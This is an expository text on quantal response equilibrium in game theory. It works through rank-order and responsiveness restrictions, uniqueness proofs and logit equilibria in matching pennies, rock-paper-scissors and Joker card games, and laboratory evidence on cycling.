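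In the chicken game, symmetry reduces the permitted share of the square from 27 to 20 percent. For example, it rules out the profile in which Row plays Up with probability 0.7 and Column plays Left with probability 0.6. Row's stakes are then 1 and Column's are 1.7, so Column's probability should be farther from one half than Row's. Friedman and Mauersberger find reductions of more than half in their own examples.

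Symmetry rules out some implausible profiles. Suppose each of three players can pay a cost to provide a benefit of 8 to everyone, and one provider is enough. The cost is 0.3 for 90 percent of people and 1.5 for the rest. If low-cost players provide the benefit 52 percent of the time and high-cost players 70 percent, low-cost players gain 1.41 on average from providing rather than not providing, and high-cost players gain 0.21. Both groups choose the better action more often, so the profile satisfies rank-order, even though high-cost players gain less from providing and do it more often. In a symmetric QRE, low-cost players always provide more often than high-cost players.

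A game like this has several payoff vectors because players' private costs differ. Friedman and Gonçalves (2023), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, characterise the full set of QRE for a class of two-action games in which such private differences vary continuously. They use the result to build tests that do not depend on logit.

Equal noise is a reasonable starting point for laboratory games, even if some subjects play more carefully than others. If experimenters assign roles at random, each role contains the same mixture of careful and careless players. The average response function is then the same for both roles, as long as individuals respond the same way in either role.

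That last condition can fail when one role is harder than the other. Friedman and Mauersberger found signs of this in four matching pennies games from an earlier experiment, where one player's choices were consistently too extreme for the stakes. That player had the easier decision, because one action was clearly better whenever the player believed the opponent favoured one side. They infer that a player who faces smaller stakes but chooses more extremely is the less noisy of the two.

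Translation invariance is also open to question, because it excludes the power rule, which Laury and Holt's high-stakes experiment favoured. Friedman and Mauersberger also develop a version in which multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. This version reverses the verdict on their example. The first player's better action pays 3 times as much as the worse one, and the second player's only 2.5 times as much, so the first player should be more extreme. The frequencies of 80 and 70 percent then satisfy the theory. A rejection of symmetric QRE in a single game could therefore mean that the players are not equally noisy, or that their errors depend on payoff ratios instead of differences.

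## Two-action games with cyclic best responses

In ordinary matching pennies, the even mix is both the Nash equilibrium and the only regular QRE. Changing one payoff is enough to separate the two theories. Goeree and colleagues study this version of the game, where X can be any number above −1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Ordinary matching pennies is the case X = 1, and the best responses form the same cycle for every X above −1. If X were below −1, Row would prefer Down whatever Column did, so there would be no cycle.

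When Row plays Up with probability q and Column plays Left with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

- Up: (X + 1)p − 1
- Down: 1 − 2p
- Left: 1 − 2q
- Right: 2q − 1

Up's expected payoff exceeds Down's by (X + 3)p − 2, and Right's exceeds Left's by 4q − 2. As in ordinary matching pennies, both differences must be zero in a Nash equilibrium, so the only equilibrium is q = 1/2 and p = 2/(X + 3).

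If X rises from 1 to 9, Column's Nash probability of Left falls from one half to one sixth, while Row's probability of Up stays at one half.

### What rank-order rules out

Let X be 9. Up is better than Down when p is above 1/6, and Right is better than Left when q is above 1/2. The rank-order axiom requires each player to choose the better action more than half the time. The lines p = 1/6, p = 1/2 and q = 1/2 divide the square of possible profiles into six blocks, and at least one player violates the axiom in five of them.

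| | p below 1/6 | p between 1/6 and 1/2 | p above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **q above 1/2** | Row violates it | both satisfy it | Column violates it |
| **q below 1/2** | Column violates it | both violate it | Row violates it |

Following the cycle of best responses, as in ordinary matching pennies, gives the same result. For example, if p is below 1/6, Row must favour Down, so Column must favour Left, which contradicts the assumption that p is below 1/6.

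The borderline cases are impossible too. If p were 1/6, Row's actions would tie, and continuity and rank-order would require q = 1/2. But then Column's actions would also tie, which would require p = 1/2 and contradict p = 1/6. So the Nash equilibrium is not a regular QRE. It lies at a corner of the permitted rectangle, and regular QRE can only approach it.

The rectangle is 1/2 high and 1/3 wide, so it covers one sixth of the square. Every point inside it is a regular QRE for some response functions, because each player chooses the action with the higher expected payoff more often.

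For any X above 1, the same argument leaves q above 1/2 and p between 2/(X + 3) and 1/2. The area of this rectangle is

1/2 × [1/2 − 2/(X + 3)] = (X − 1)/(4X + 12).

At X = 1 the area is zero, and only the even mix remains. At X = 2 it is 5 percent of the square, and as X grows it approaches 25 percent. So rank-order is most precise when the game is nearly symmetric. It never sets an upper limit below 1 on q, so it predicts only a direction for Row.

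When X is between −1 and 1, the rectangle is on the other side of the centre, with q below 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 2/(X + 3). For X = 0 it covers one twelfth of the square. The rectangles for X = 9 and X = 0 touch only at the even mix. If all profiles were equally likely, the results of both games would fall in their respective rectangles with probability 1/72. Goeree and colleagues point out that this test doesn't require the noise to be the same in both games.

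The region is a single rectangle only because Column's payoffs are symmetric. Friedman and Mauersberger give the region for matching pennies games in general, and it usually has two parts. For example, if X stays at 9 and Column's payoff from Left against Down rises from 1 to 5, Column is indifferent when q is 3/4. The regular QRE are then the profiles with either q above 3/4 and p between 1/6 and 1/2, or q between 1/2 and 3/4 and p above 1/2. Row can therefore play Up either more or less often than in the Nash equilibrium.

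Noise in players' beliefs would produce the same rectangle as noise in their choices. Friedman and Ward consider players whose beliefs vary from one occasion to the next but are correct at the median. Suppose Row always best responds to its current belief. If p is above 1/6, more than half of Row's beliefs are too, so Row plays Up more than half the time. We therefore cannot tell from the choice frequencies in one game whether the noise is in the players' choices or in their beliefs.

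If both beliefs and actions are noisy, the restriction is much weaker. Row might hold a belief above 1/6 only slightly more than half the time, and play Up only slightly more than half the time when holding it. So q must be above 1/4 but need not be above 1/2. Friedman and Ward's limits for this case allow 52 percent of the square when X is 9, about three times as much as regular QRE. The sharp prediction from rank-order therefore depends on correct beliefs as well as on the axiom.

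### Why there is only one equilibrium

The rank-order axiom permits a whole rectangle because it does not specify the response functions. For any given response functions, responsiveness implies that the game has only one QRE.

When p rises, Up's expected payoff rises and Down's falls. By responsiveness, both changes make Row play Up more often, because with two actions, playing Down less means playing Up more. So q is a strictly increasing function of p. When q rises, Left's expected payoff falls and Right's rises, so by the same argument p is a strictly decreasing function of q.

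Suppose there were two equilibria, with p higher in the second. Because Row's curve rises, q would also be higher in the second. But because Column's curve falls, a higher q would require a lower p, which is a contradiction. If p were the same in both, q would be too, so there is at most one equilibrium. Continuity guarantees at least one.

The proof doesn't use rank-order, and rank-order could not replace responsiveness. Suppose Row plays Up with probability 0.85 when p is 0.25, and with probability 0.70 when p is 0.40. Up is better in both cases, so Row satisfies rank-order. But Up's lead is 1 when p is 0.25 and 2.8 when p is 0.40, so Row plays Up less often when its lead is larger, which violates responsiveness. Suppose also that Column plays Left with probability 0.25 when q is 0.85, and with probability 0.40 when q is 0.70. Column satisfies both axioms. Both profiles are then equilibria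 of the X = 9 game for the same pair of response functions.

The proof works for any two-action game with cyclic best responses, because one curve always rises and the other falls. Melo and colleagues combine the two axioms similarly for three-action games, where the argument takes more steps.

For logit, uniqueness can also be proved with any number of actions if the game is zero-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose there were two logit equilibria. For each action, take the product of the change in its probability between them and the change in the logarithm of that probability. The two changes always have the same sign, so the products have a positive sum unless the equilibria are identical. By the logit formula, this sum equals λ times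 the sum obtained by replacing the changes in logarithms with changes in expected payoffs. Added up over the players, the payoff terms reduce to total payoffs at various profiles, which are all zero in a zero-sum game, so the equilibria must be identical.

The game with X = 9 is not zero-sum, but the argument from rising and falling curves still applies to it and holds for every responsive rule. The argument works only because each player has two actions.

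### Why raising X changes Row's behaviour

Regular QRE predicts an own-payoff effect, in which Row plays Up more often and Column plays Left less often as X rises. The increase in Up is intuitive but needs a proof, because a higher X makes Up more attractive while Column's move away from Left makes it less attractive.

Suppose X rises and the response functions stay the same. Let (q, p) be the old equilibrium and (q′, p′) the new one.

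1. Suppose p′ were at least as large as p. Up's expected payoff, (X + 1)p − 1, would then be higher than before, and Down's would be no higher.
2. By responsiveness, Row would play Up more often, so q′ would be larger than q.
3. Column's curve falls as q rises, so p′ would be smaller than p. This contradicts the first step, so p′ must be smaller than p.
4. Column plays Left less often only if Row plays Up more often, so q′ must be larger than q.

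Column's reaction can therefore weaken the effect of the higher payoff on Row but cannot cancel it. The proof uses responsiveness for both players. It also uses interiority, because X would not affect Up's expected payoff if Column never played Left.

With logit and λ = 1, the equilibria are:

| X | Nash q | Nash p | Logit q | Logit p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
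| 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.401 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.759 | 0.262 |
| 19 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.878 | 0.181 |

If Column kept playing Left half the time as X rose from 1 to 9, Row would play Up with probability 0.98. Column's shift toward Right reduces this to 0.76, removing almost half of the direct effect.

The own-payoff effect holds even when a player violates rank-order. Suppose both players use logit with λ = 1, but Column has a habit of playing Left that acts like a bonus of 2 added to Left's payoff. At X = 9, Row plays Up with probability 0.985 and Column plays Left with probability 0.515. Column violates rank-order by playing Left more often even though Right's expected payoff, excluding the bonus, is 1.94 higher, so the profile lies outside the rectangle. There is still only one equilibrium, and raising X still raises q and lowers p.

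Rank-order alone gives a weaker version of the effect. It requires q to be below 1/2 when X is below 1 and above 1/2 when X is above 1, but it doesn't restrict how q differs between two games on the same side of 1. For example, Row could play Up with probability 0.8 at X = 2 and only 0.6 at X = 9, while Column plays Left with probability 0.45 and then 0.30. Both profiles lie inside their rectangles, but together they violate responsiveness if the same response functions apply to both games. That assumption needs some defence, since higher stakes or more practice might change how noisy people's choices are.

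Friedman and Ward show that these restrictions are complete in a similar family of games. In their version, Row gets X at Up and Left, 20 at Down and Right, and nothing otherwise, while Column gets 20 whenever Row gets nothing. Take any finite number of these games with different values of X. Some fixed regular response functions can produce the observed choice frequencies exactly when two conditions hold:

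- Each game's frequencies lie inside that game's rectangle.
- As X rises, q strictly rises and p strictly falls.

The first condition comes from rank-order and the second from responsiveness. A researcher who wants a sharper test from such games must assume more than the four axioms.

### The logit equilibrium at X = 9

In the X = 9 game, the logit equilibrium solves

q = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(12p − 2))] and p = 1 / [1 + exp(λ(4q − 2))].

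With λ = 1 the solution is q = 0.759 and p = 0.262, which can be checked by substitution. At p = 0.262, Row's lead is 12 × 0.262 − 2 = 1.14, so under the logit rule Row takes the action with this lead about 76 percent of the time. Right's lead is 4 × 0.759 − 2 = 1.04, so Column plays Right about 74 percent of the time and Left about 26 percent.

As λ rises from zero, the equilibrium moves along a curve from the centre of the square to the Nash equilibrium.

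| λ | q (Up) | p (Left) | Lead of Up | Lead of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.596 | 0.490 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.701 | 0.450 | 3.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.777 | 0.327 | 1.92 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.262 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.197 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.172 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| limit as λ grows | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As λ increases, Column's probability of Left falls throughout, from 1/2 to 1/6, while Row's probability of Up rises to a peak of about 0.78 near λ = 0.65 and then returns to 1/2. When both players are very noisy, Up has a much higher expected payoff than Down, and Column has little reason to favour either side. A little precision therefore changes Row's behaviour much more than Column's. As Row favours Up, Column moves to Right, and Up's advantage shrinks. At high precision the advantage is so small that Row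 chooses Up only slightly more than half the time.

Row's departure from Nash behaviour is therefore largest at a moderate noise level, and q alone does not identify λ. Row plays Up 70 percent of the time both at λ = 0.25 and at some λ between 1 and 2. Column's behaviour distinguishes the two cases, because p is 0.45 in the first and close to 0.21 in the second.

The equilibrium is unique at every λ, but players who reply to each other's latest behaviour may never reach it. Suppose λ = 1, Column starts at q = 1/2, and the players take turns switching fully to their logit response. Row replies with 0.98, Column with 0.13, Row with 0.38 and Column with 0.61. The replies eventually alternate between 0.37 and nearly 1 for Row, and between 0.12 and 0.63 for Column. If each player moves only a tenth of the way toward the logit response at each step, the probabilities spiral in to 0.759 for Row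 and 0.262 for Column. The usual defence of assuming correct beliefs is that players learn, which is more convincing in this game if they adjust slowly or average over a long history.

The same problem affects computation. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* warns that repeatedly applying the response functions will not generally find a QRE. It recommends Turocy's method, which numerically follows the path of logit equilibria from one value of λ to the next.

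### Separate noise levels

The logit path is only a curve because both players have the same λ. With a separate λ for each player, logit can reach every point of the rectangle. Given any q and p, we can solve the two logit equations for the precisions:

λ for Row = ln[q/(1 − q)] / (12p − 2)

λ for Column = ln[(1 − p)/p] / (4q − 2)

For example, the profile q = 0.9 and p = 0.4 needs a precision of 0.78 for Row and 0.25 for Column. The profile q = 0.6 and p = 0.2 needs 1.01 for Row and 3.47 for Column. Inside the rectangle, all numerators and denominators are positive, so both precisions are positive. In each of the other five blocks, at least one precision is negative, which would mean that player chooses the worse action more often.

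Any exchangeable shocks with full support can do what logit does here, so a perfect fit in a single game with two free noise levels is evidence for rank-order, but not for logit or any other particular shape of noise.

### Equal noise and symmetric QRE

Requiring both players to have equal noise restores some precision without assuming logit. In a symmetric QRE, the player with the larger stakes must also have the more extreme choice probabilities. At X = 9, Row's stakes are 12p − 2 and Column's are 4q − 2, so Row has the larger stakes when q is below 3p. Row plays Up with probability q and Column plays Right with probability 1 − p, so Row's choices are more extreme when q is above 1 − p.

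The lines q = 3p and q = 1 − p divide the rectangle into four parts.

| Part of the rectangle | Larger stakes | More extreme | Symmetric QRE? | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q below 3p and above 1 − p | Row | Row | yes | 8.3% |
| q above 3p and below 1 − p | Column | Column | yes | 1.4% |
| q above both lines | Column | Row | no | 2.8% |
| q below both lines | Row | Column | no | 4.2% |

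Assuming equal noise reduces the permitted share of the square from 16.7 to 9.7 percent. For example, it rules out q = 0.9 and p = 0.2, where Row has stakes of only 0.4 but chooses its better action 90 percent of the time, while Column has stakes of 1.6 and chooses its better action 80 percent of the time. Such a result would suggest that Row is less noisy, and a result below both lines would suggest that Column is.

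The logit equilibrium at λ = 1 meets the condition. Row has slightly larger stakes than Column (1.15 against 1.03) and chooses its better action slightly more often (with probability 0.76 against 0.74). At λ = 2, Column has the larger stakes and chooses its better action more often, so the equilibrium has moved into the other part of the permitted region.

The two permitted parts touch at a single point, q = 3/4 and p = 1/4. The first part has the centre of the square on its boundary, and the second has the Nash equilibrium at a corner. The logit path runs from the first part to the second, so it must pass through this point. Friedman and Mauersberger use such points to find certain logit equilibria exactly, although most can only be computed numerically. At this point, each player has a lead of 1 and chooses the better action with probability 3/4, so λ = ln 3, or about 1.10.

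If both players have normally distributed shocks of the same size, the equilibrium also moves from the centre to the Nash equilibrium as the shocks shrink. It passes through the same point, q = 3/4 and p = 1/4, when the shocks are just large enough that a player chooses the better action three quarters of the time if its expected payoff is higher by 1. The functional form affects the rest of the path, but the path passes through that point in every model with equal noise of this kind.

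### When both curves rise

In a coordination game, each player wants to match the other, so both response curves rise and can cross more than once. In the two-player effort game with three QRE, for example, high effort pays p − 0.4 more than low effort, where p is now the probability that the other player chooses high effort and 0.4 is the extra cost. With logit and λ = 10, each player chooses high effort with probability of about 0.02, 0.33 or 0.997 in the three equilibria. With λ = 5, only one equilibrium remains, at about 0.94.

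Raising the payoff of an action can also make players choose it less often. If the cost of high effort falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and λ is 10, the probability of high effort in the middle equilibrium falls from 0.33 to 0.23, even though both players' response functions are responsive. At the old probability of 0.33, high effort would now be too attractive, so the equilibrium requires each player to believe that the other is less likely to choose it. Goeree and colleagues argue that the middle equilibrium is unstable, since a small move away from it leads players toward one of the other two. The change has the usual direction at the outer equilibria, but a researcher needs an argument about stability to predict it, whereas responsiveness is enough in a cyclic game with two actions.

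## Three-action games with cyclic best responses

Best responses can also cycle when each player has three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's are the negatives of these.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

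In the only Nash equilibrium, as in matching pennies, each player chooses every action with equal probability. This is also the only regular QRE. The proof requires rank-order and, for ties, its consequence under continuity that actions with equal expected payoffs are equally likely. It does not require responsiveness.

### Why rank-order forces the even mix

Take any player with three actions, and write σⱼ for the probability of action j and πⱼ for its expected payoff. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

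(σ₁ − σ₂)(π₁ − π₂) + (σ₁ − σ₃)(π₁ − π₃) + (σ₂ − σ₃)(π₂ − π₃) = 3(σ₁π₁ + σ₂π₂ + σ₃π₃) − (π₁ + π₂ + π₃).

Under rank-order, each product on the left is positive if the two payoffs differ and zero if they are equal, so the right side is positive unless all three payoffs are equal. Dividing by 3 shows that, outside that case, the player earns more than the average of the three payoffs, which is the expected payoff from uniform play.

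In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play has an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does, because one of the three actions wins, one ties and one loses. A regular QRE gives better actions higher probability, so each player earns more than zero on average, unless that player's three actions have equal expected payoffs, in which case the player earns zero. The game is zero-sum, so if one player earned more than zero, the other would earn less than zero, which is impossible. Both players therefore earn zero, and each player's actions have equal expected payoffs. Such actions have equal probabilities in a regular QRE, so both players choose each action a third of the time.

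The proof also covers larger versions of the game, such as one with five actions in which each beats two others and loses to the remaining two.

### Raising one payoff

If Row wins 2 instead of 1 when its rock beats scissors, Row still mixes evenly in the new Nash equilibrium, while Column plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4. This equilibrium is not a regular QRE, because Column's actions have equal expected payoffs but unequal probabilities. Both players mixing evenly is not a regular QRE either, because Row would then expect 1/3 from rock and 0 from each other action, and so would have to play rock more often than the others.

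Many other profiles satisfy rank-order. Here is one:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's probability | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Row's expected payoff | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Column's probability | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Column's expected payoff | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

No two numbers in any line are equal, so a small enough change in the probabilities leaves every ranking unchanged. All nearby profiles are therefore regular QRE too, and the profiles that satisfy rank-order now form a region instead of a single point.

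The earnings argument still restricts this region. Let Row play rock with probability r and Column play scissors with probability s. The players' payoffs now add up to 1 when Row plays rock and Column plays scissors, and to zero otherwise, so their expected total is rs. Each player earns at least what uniform play would earn, which is s/3 for Row and zero for Column, so rs is at least s/3 and r is at least 1/3. But r cannot equal 1/3, because each player's actions would then all be tied and both players would have to mix evenly, which has just been ruled out.

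The same argument applies to any of Row's nine payoffs. If a payoff from one action rises, Row plays that action more than a third of the time, and if it falls, less than a third. So rank-order alone gives the direction of the own-payoff effect, as it did with two actions. Nash equilibrium predicts no change in Row's behaviour for small payoff changes of this kind.

### The Joker games

Melo and colleagues studied four card games in which the bounds are much tighter. Each player chooses card 1, card 2 or the Joker. The games are variants of one that O'Neill introduced in 1987, and Game 1 has these payoffs:

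| | 1 | 2 | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 10, 30 |
| **2** | 30, 10 | 10, 30 | 10, 30 |
| **Joker** | 10, 30 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 |

The other three games change only Row's payoffs:

- In Game 2, Row gets 55 instead of 30 when both players choose the Joker.
- In Game 3, Row gets 25 instead of 10 when both choose card 1 or both choose card 2.
- In Game 4, Row gets 20 instead of 10 when both choose card 1.

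Since Column's payoffs never change, Row's Nash probabilities are 1/3 for each card in all four games.

Row plays card 1, card 2 and the Joker with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q_J, and Column plays them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p_J. Each of Column's cards loses to exactly one of Row's, so Column's expected payoffs are 30 − 20q₂ from card 1, 30 − 20q₁ from card 2 and 30 − 20q_J from the Joker. In Game 1, Row's expected payoffs from the same cards are 10 + 20p₂, 10 + 20p₁ and 10 + 20p_J, respectively.

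The proof for Game 1 follows the best responses round until they contradict the starting assumption.

1. Suppose q₁ is larger than q₂. Column's card 1 then pays more than card 2, so by rank-order p₁ is larger than p₂. But then Row's card 2 pays more than card 1, so q₂ must be larger than q₁, a contradiction. Starting with q₂ larger fails in the same way, so q₁ = q₂. Column's cards 1 and 2 are now tied, so p₁ = p₂.
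2. Call these common probabilities q and p, so that the Jokers have probabilities 1 − 2q and 1 − 2p. Suppose q is above 1/3. Row then plays the Joker less often than the other cards, which makes the Joker Column's best card, so p is below 1/3. Column's frequent Jokers make the Joker Row's best card as well, so q must be below 1/3, another contradiction. Starting with q below 1/3 also fails.

So q is 1/3. Column's cards are then all tied, and p is 1/3 too.

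In Game 2, Row's cards 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as before, so the first step still gives q₁ = q₂ and p₁ = p₂. The Joker now pays Row 10 + 45p_J, or 55 − 90p, while each of the other cards pays 10 + 20p. The Joker is therefore better when p is below 9/22, about 0.41.

If q were 1/3 or more, Column's Joker would be at least as good as its other cards, so p would be at most 1/3. That is below 9/22, so Row would favour the Joker and q would be below 1/3, a contradiction. Hence q is below 1/3, Column's Joker is its worst card, and p is above 1/3. Also, p must be below 9/22, because otherwise Row's Joker would be no better than its other cards and q would be at least 1/3.

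Similar arguments work for the last two games, although in Game 4 the tied cards are 2 and Joker for Row, and 1 and Joker for Column.

| Game | Equal probabilities | Row's common probability | Column's common probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | q₁ = q₂ and p₁ = p₂ | below 1/3 | between 1/3 and 9/22 |
| 3 | q₁ = q₂ and p₁ = p₂ | between 1/3 and 1/2 | between 4/15 and 1/3 |
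| 4 | q₂ = q_J and p₁ = p_J | below 1/3 | between 1/3 and 2/5 |

For Game 3, the proposition in the paper prints 1/4 as Column's lower bound, but the proof gives 4/15, where Row's three cards tie.

In each changed game, Row plays the improved card or cards more often than in the Nash equilibrium, and Column's probabilities lie between the even mix and its Nash mix. In Game 2 under logit with λ = 0.1, for example, Row plays the Joker with probability 0.44 and Column with probability 0.27, compared with Nash probabilities of 0.33 and 0.18.

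The exact equalities hold because swapping cards 1 and 2 for both players leaves the payoffs in Game 2 unchanged. They make the rank-order axiom much more restrictive here than in the altered rock-paper-scissors game, where no two actions are interchangeable.

### Where the uniqueness argument needs help

With two actions, responsiveness implies that one player's curve rises and the other's falls, so the curves cross only once. The same argument seems to apply to the Joker games, because the equalities leave each player with only one unknown probability. In Game 2, a higher p raises Row's payoffs from cards 1 and 2 and lowers the payoff from the Joker, so q should rise. A higher q has the opposite effect on Column's payoffs, so p should fall. Melo and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is unique for every pair of regular response functions.

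Responsiveness covers a change in only one payoff, but here all three change at once. If p rises from 0.34 to 0.38 in Game 2, we can change Row's payoffs one at a time.

| Row's payoffs from 1, 2, Joker | Row's probabilities |
|---|---|
| 16.8, 16.8, 24.4 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |
| 16.8, 16.8, 20.8 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| 17.6, 16.8, 20.8 | 0.33, 0.05, 0.62 |
| 17.6, 17.6, 20.8 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.66 |

Every line satisfies rank-order, and at every step the probability of the card whose payoff changed moves in the same direction as its payoff. Yet Row ends up playing the Joker more often, although its payoff has fallen and the payoffs of both other cards have risen. A regular rule can produce these numbers if it gives each card a weight that falls as the payoffs of the other two cards rise. Suppose Column then plays card 1 with probability 0.34 when q is 0.20 and 0.38 when q is 0.17. These responses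 also satisfy the axioms, and they give the game two equilibria.

The proof works if we also assume that adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs leaves the player's choice probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 0.8 from each payoff in the last line gives 16.8, 16.8 and 20. Compared with the first line, only the Joker's payoff has changed, so by responsiveness Row must play it less often. Assuming substitutability, which means that raising one card's payoff lowers the probability of each of the others, would also work. Fixed payoff shocks with full support have both properties, so the gap matters little for Melo and colleagues' test, which concerns payoff shocks.

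Uniqueness is harder to prove without symmetry in the altered rock-paper-scissors game, because each player has two free probabilities and there are no two curves to compare. Zero-sum games still have a unique logit QRE with any number of actions. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* extends that result to networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero, even though such networks can have several Nash equilibria. Outside this class, *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (Hommes and Ochea, 2012) shows that a simple three-action game can have several logit equilibria.

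### When noisy players converge

A unique equilibrium is a poor prediction if players never get near it. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) study stochastic fictitious play, in which players repeat a game, use the average of their opponent's past choices as a forecast, and receive new payoff shocks each round.

As the history grows longer, each new round changes the averages less, and they come to follow a smooth path called the perturbed best-response dynamics:

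rate of change of a player's mix = quantal response to the opponent's mix − the player's current mix.

The path stops only at a QRE. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, the averages and the players' choice probabilities converge to the unique QRE with probability one from any starting point. Earlier results of this kind covered only games with two actions per player.

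Their proof uses the fact that payoff shocks lead to the same choices as maximising expected payoff minus a control cost, which for logit is an entropy penalty. A player's shortfall is the difference between this maximum and the value of the player's current mix. Moving toward the quantal response reduces the player's own shortfall. The opponent's movement also changes the player's payoffs, which could increase the shortfall, but in a zero-sum game these effects cancel across the two players. The total shortfall therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero at the QRE.

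The theorem applies to rock-paper-scissors and to Joker Game 1, where the payoffs always add up to 40. It does not apply to the other Joker games. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) shows that Q-learning, in which players estimate the value of each action by trial and error and keep exploring, also converges to a QRE in weighted zero-sum networks.

In other games, the choices of noisy players can keep changing forever. Hofbauer and Sandholm cite a proof that stochastic fictitious play fails to converge in a three-player version of matching pennies. With two players and three actions, whether play converges can depend on the size of the payoffs for winning, tying and losing.

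### An unstable rock-paper-scissors game

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared two games in which a population plays against itself. Both have the same Nash equilibrium mix of 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors. The table gives a player's payoff in the unstable game, followed by the payoff in the stable game.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
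|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
| **Paper** | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

In the unstable game, a win pays 6 to 12 more than a tie, while a loss pays 30 to 60 less. In the stable game, these numbers are reversed.

Under logit dynamics, a small departure from equilibrium fades at a rate of 1 as players abandon their old mix, but their new responses can enlarge it. Calculations by Cason and colleagues imply that in the unstable game, near the Nash mix, these responses add to the departure at a rate of about 6λ, so it grows if λ is above roughly 1/6. Calculating at the logit equilibrium instead gives a threshold of 0.18. Just above the threshold, the population settles into a permanent cycle around the equilibrium. In the stable game, the responses shrink the departure, and the population reaches the logit equilibrium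 at every λ.

The logit equilibrium still exists in the unstable game and satisfies both axioms. At λ = 0.2 it is about 22 percent rock, 28 percent paper and 50 percent scissors. But a population that starts near this mix, and not exactly at it, moves away.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues had groups of eight students play these games in three-minute periods. Each student played against the average mix of the group and saw a coloured map of what every possible mix would currently earn. In some treatments the students could change their mix at any moment, and in others only once every nine seconds.

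With continuous adjustment, the groups cycled in the predicted direction, and the direction reversed when the experimenters relabelled the unstable game to reverse its best responses. The cycles were larger in the unstable game, as the theory predicts, but they also persisted in the stable game, where the group mix stayed about 0.1 from the equilibrium even in later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps that were too large. With λ = 0.2, the stable game's equilibrium attracts the population only if each step covers less than 30 percent of the distance to the logit response.

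In the unstable game, when each student's mix could change only gradually, average choices were 23 percent rock, 28 percent paper and 49 percent scissors, very close to the logit equilibrium at λ = 0.2. A researcher who saw only these averages might conclude that the students had settled at that equilibrium, even though their choices kept changing.

Cycling also complicates a test of rank-order. In five of the eight treatments that used the two games in the table, the actions students chose more often had higher expected payoffs, calculated from the average choices. In the other three, all with continuous adjustment, students chose one action more often than another that paid up to 1.4 points more. These small failures are weak evidence against the axiom, because students responding to a group whose choices kept changing could have followed rank-order at each moment and still violated it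 on average.

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game with slower, simultaneous choices. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports significant cycles in all the simultaneous treatments after correcting two mistakes in the counting method.

A larger experiment by Wang, Xu and Zhou, reported in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), supports the comment. They divided 360 students into groups of six, and each student played 300 rounds against randomly chosen members of their group. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. The even mix is a Nash equilibrium and a regular QRE at all of these payoffs, and average choices were close to it, with 36 percent rock, 33 percent paper and 32 percent scissors. But at every payoff level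 the groups tended to drift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, completing a cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average. The drift did not disappear with experience and was slightly faster in the second half of the session.

Wang and colleagues trace the cycles to how students reacted to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last choice. A model with these reactions, measured from the data, predicted the speed of the cycles well. QRE does not include such reactions, because its choice probabilities stay the same from round to round.

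## Testing responsiveness across games

To test responsiveness, an experimenter has to compare at least two games. When the experimenter changes an entry in the payoff table, the opponent will usually react.

Raising a payoff entry can even lower the expected payoff of its own action. This happens in the matching pennies game where Row gets X at Up and Left if Row must also pay a fine of 10 whenever Column plays Right. Row pays the fine under either action, so it doesn't affect a logit player's choices, and the equilibria with λ = 1 are the same as without the fine. When X rises from 1 to 9, Column's probability of Left falls from 0.50 to 0.26, so Row pays the fine more often, and Up's expected payoff falls despite the higher X.

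| X | Expected payoff of Up | Expected payoff of Down | Row's probability of Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.00 | −5.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −5.76 | −6.90 | 0.76 |

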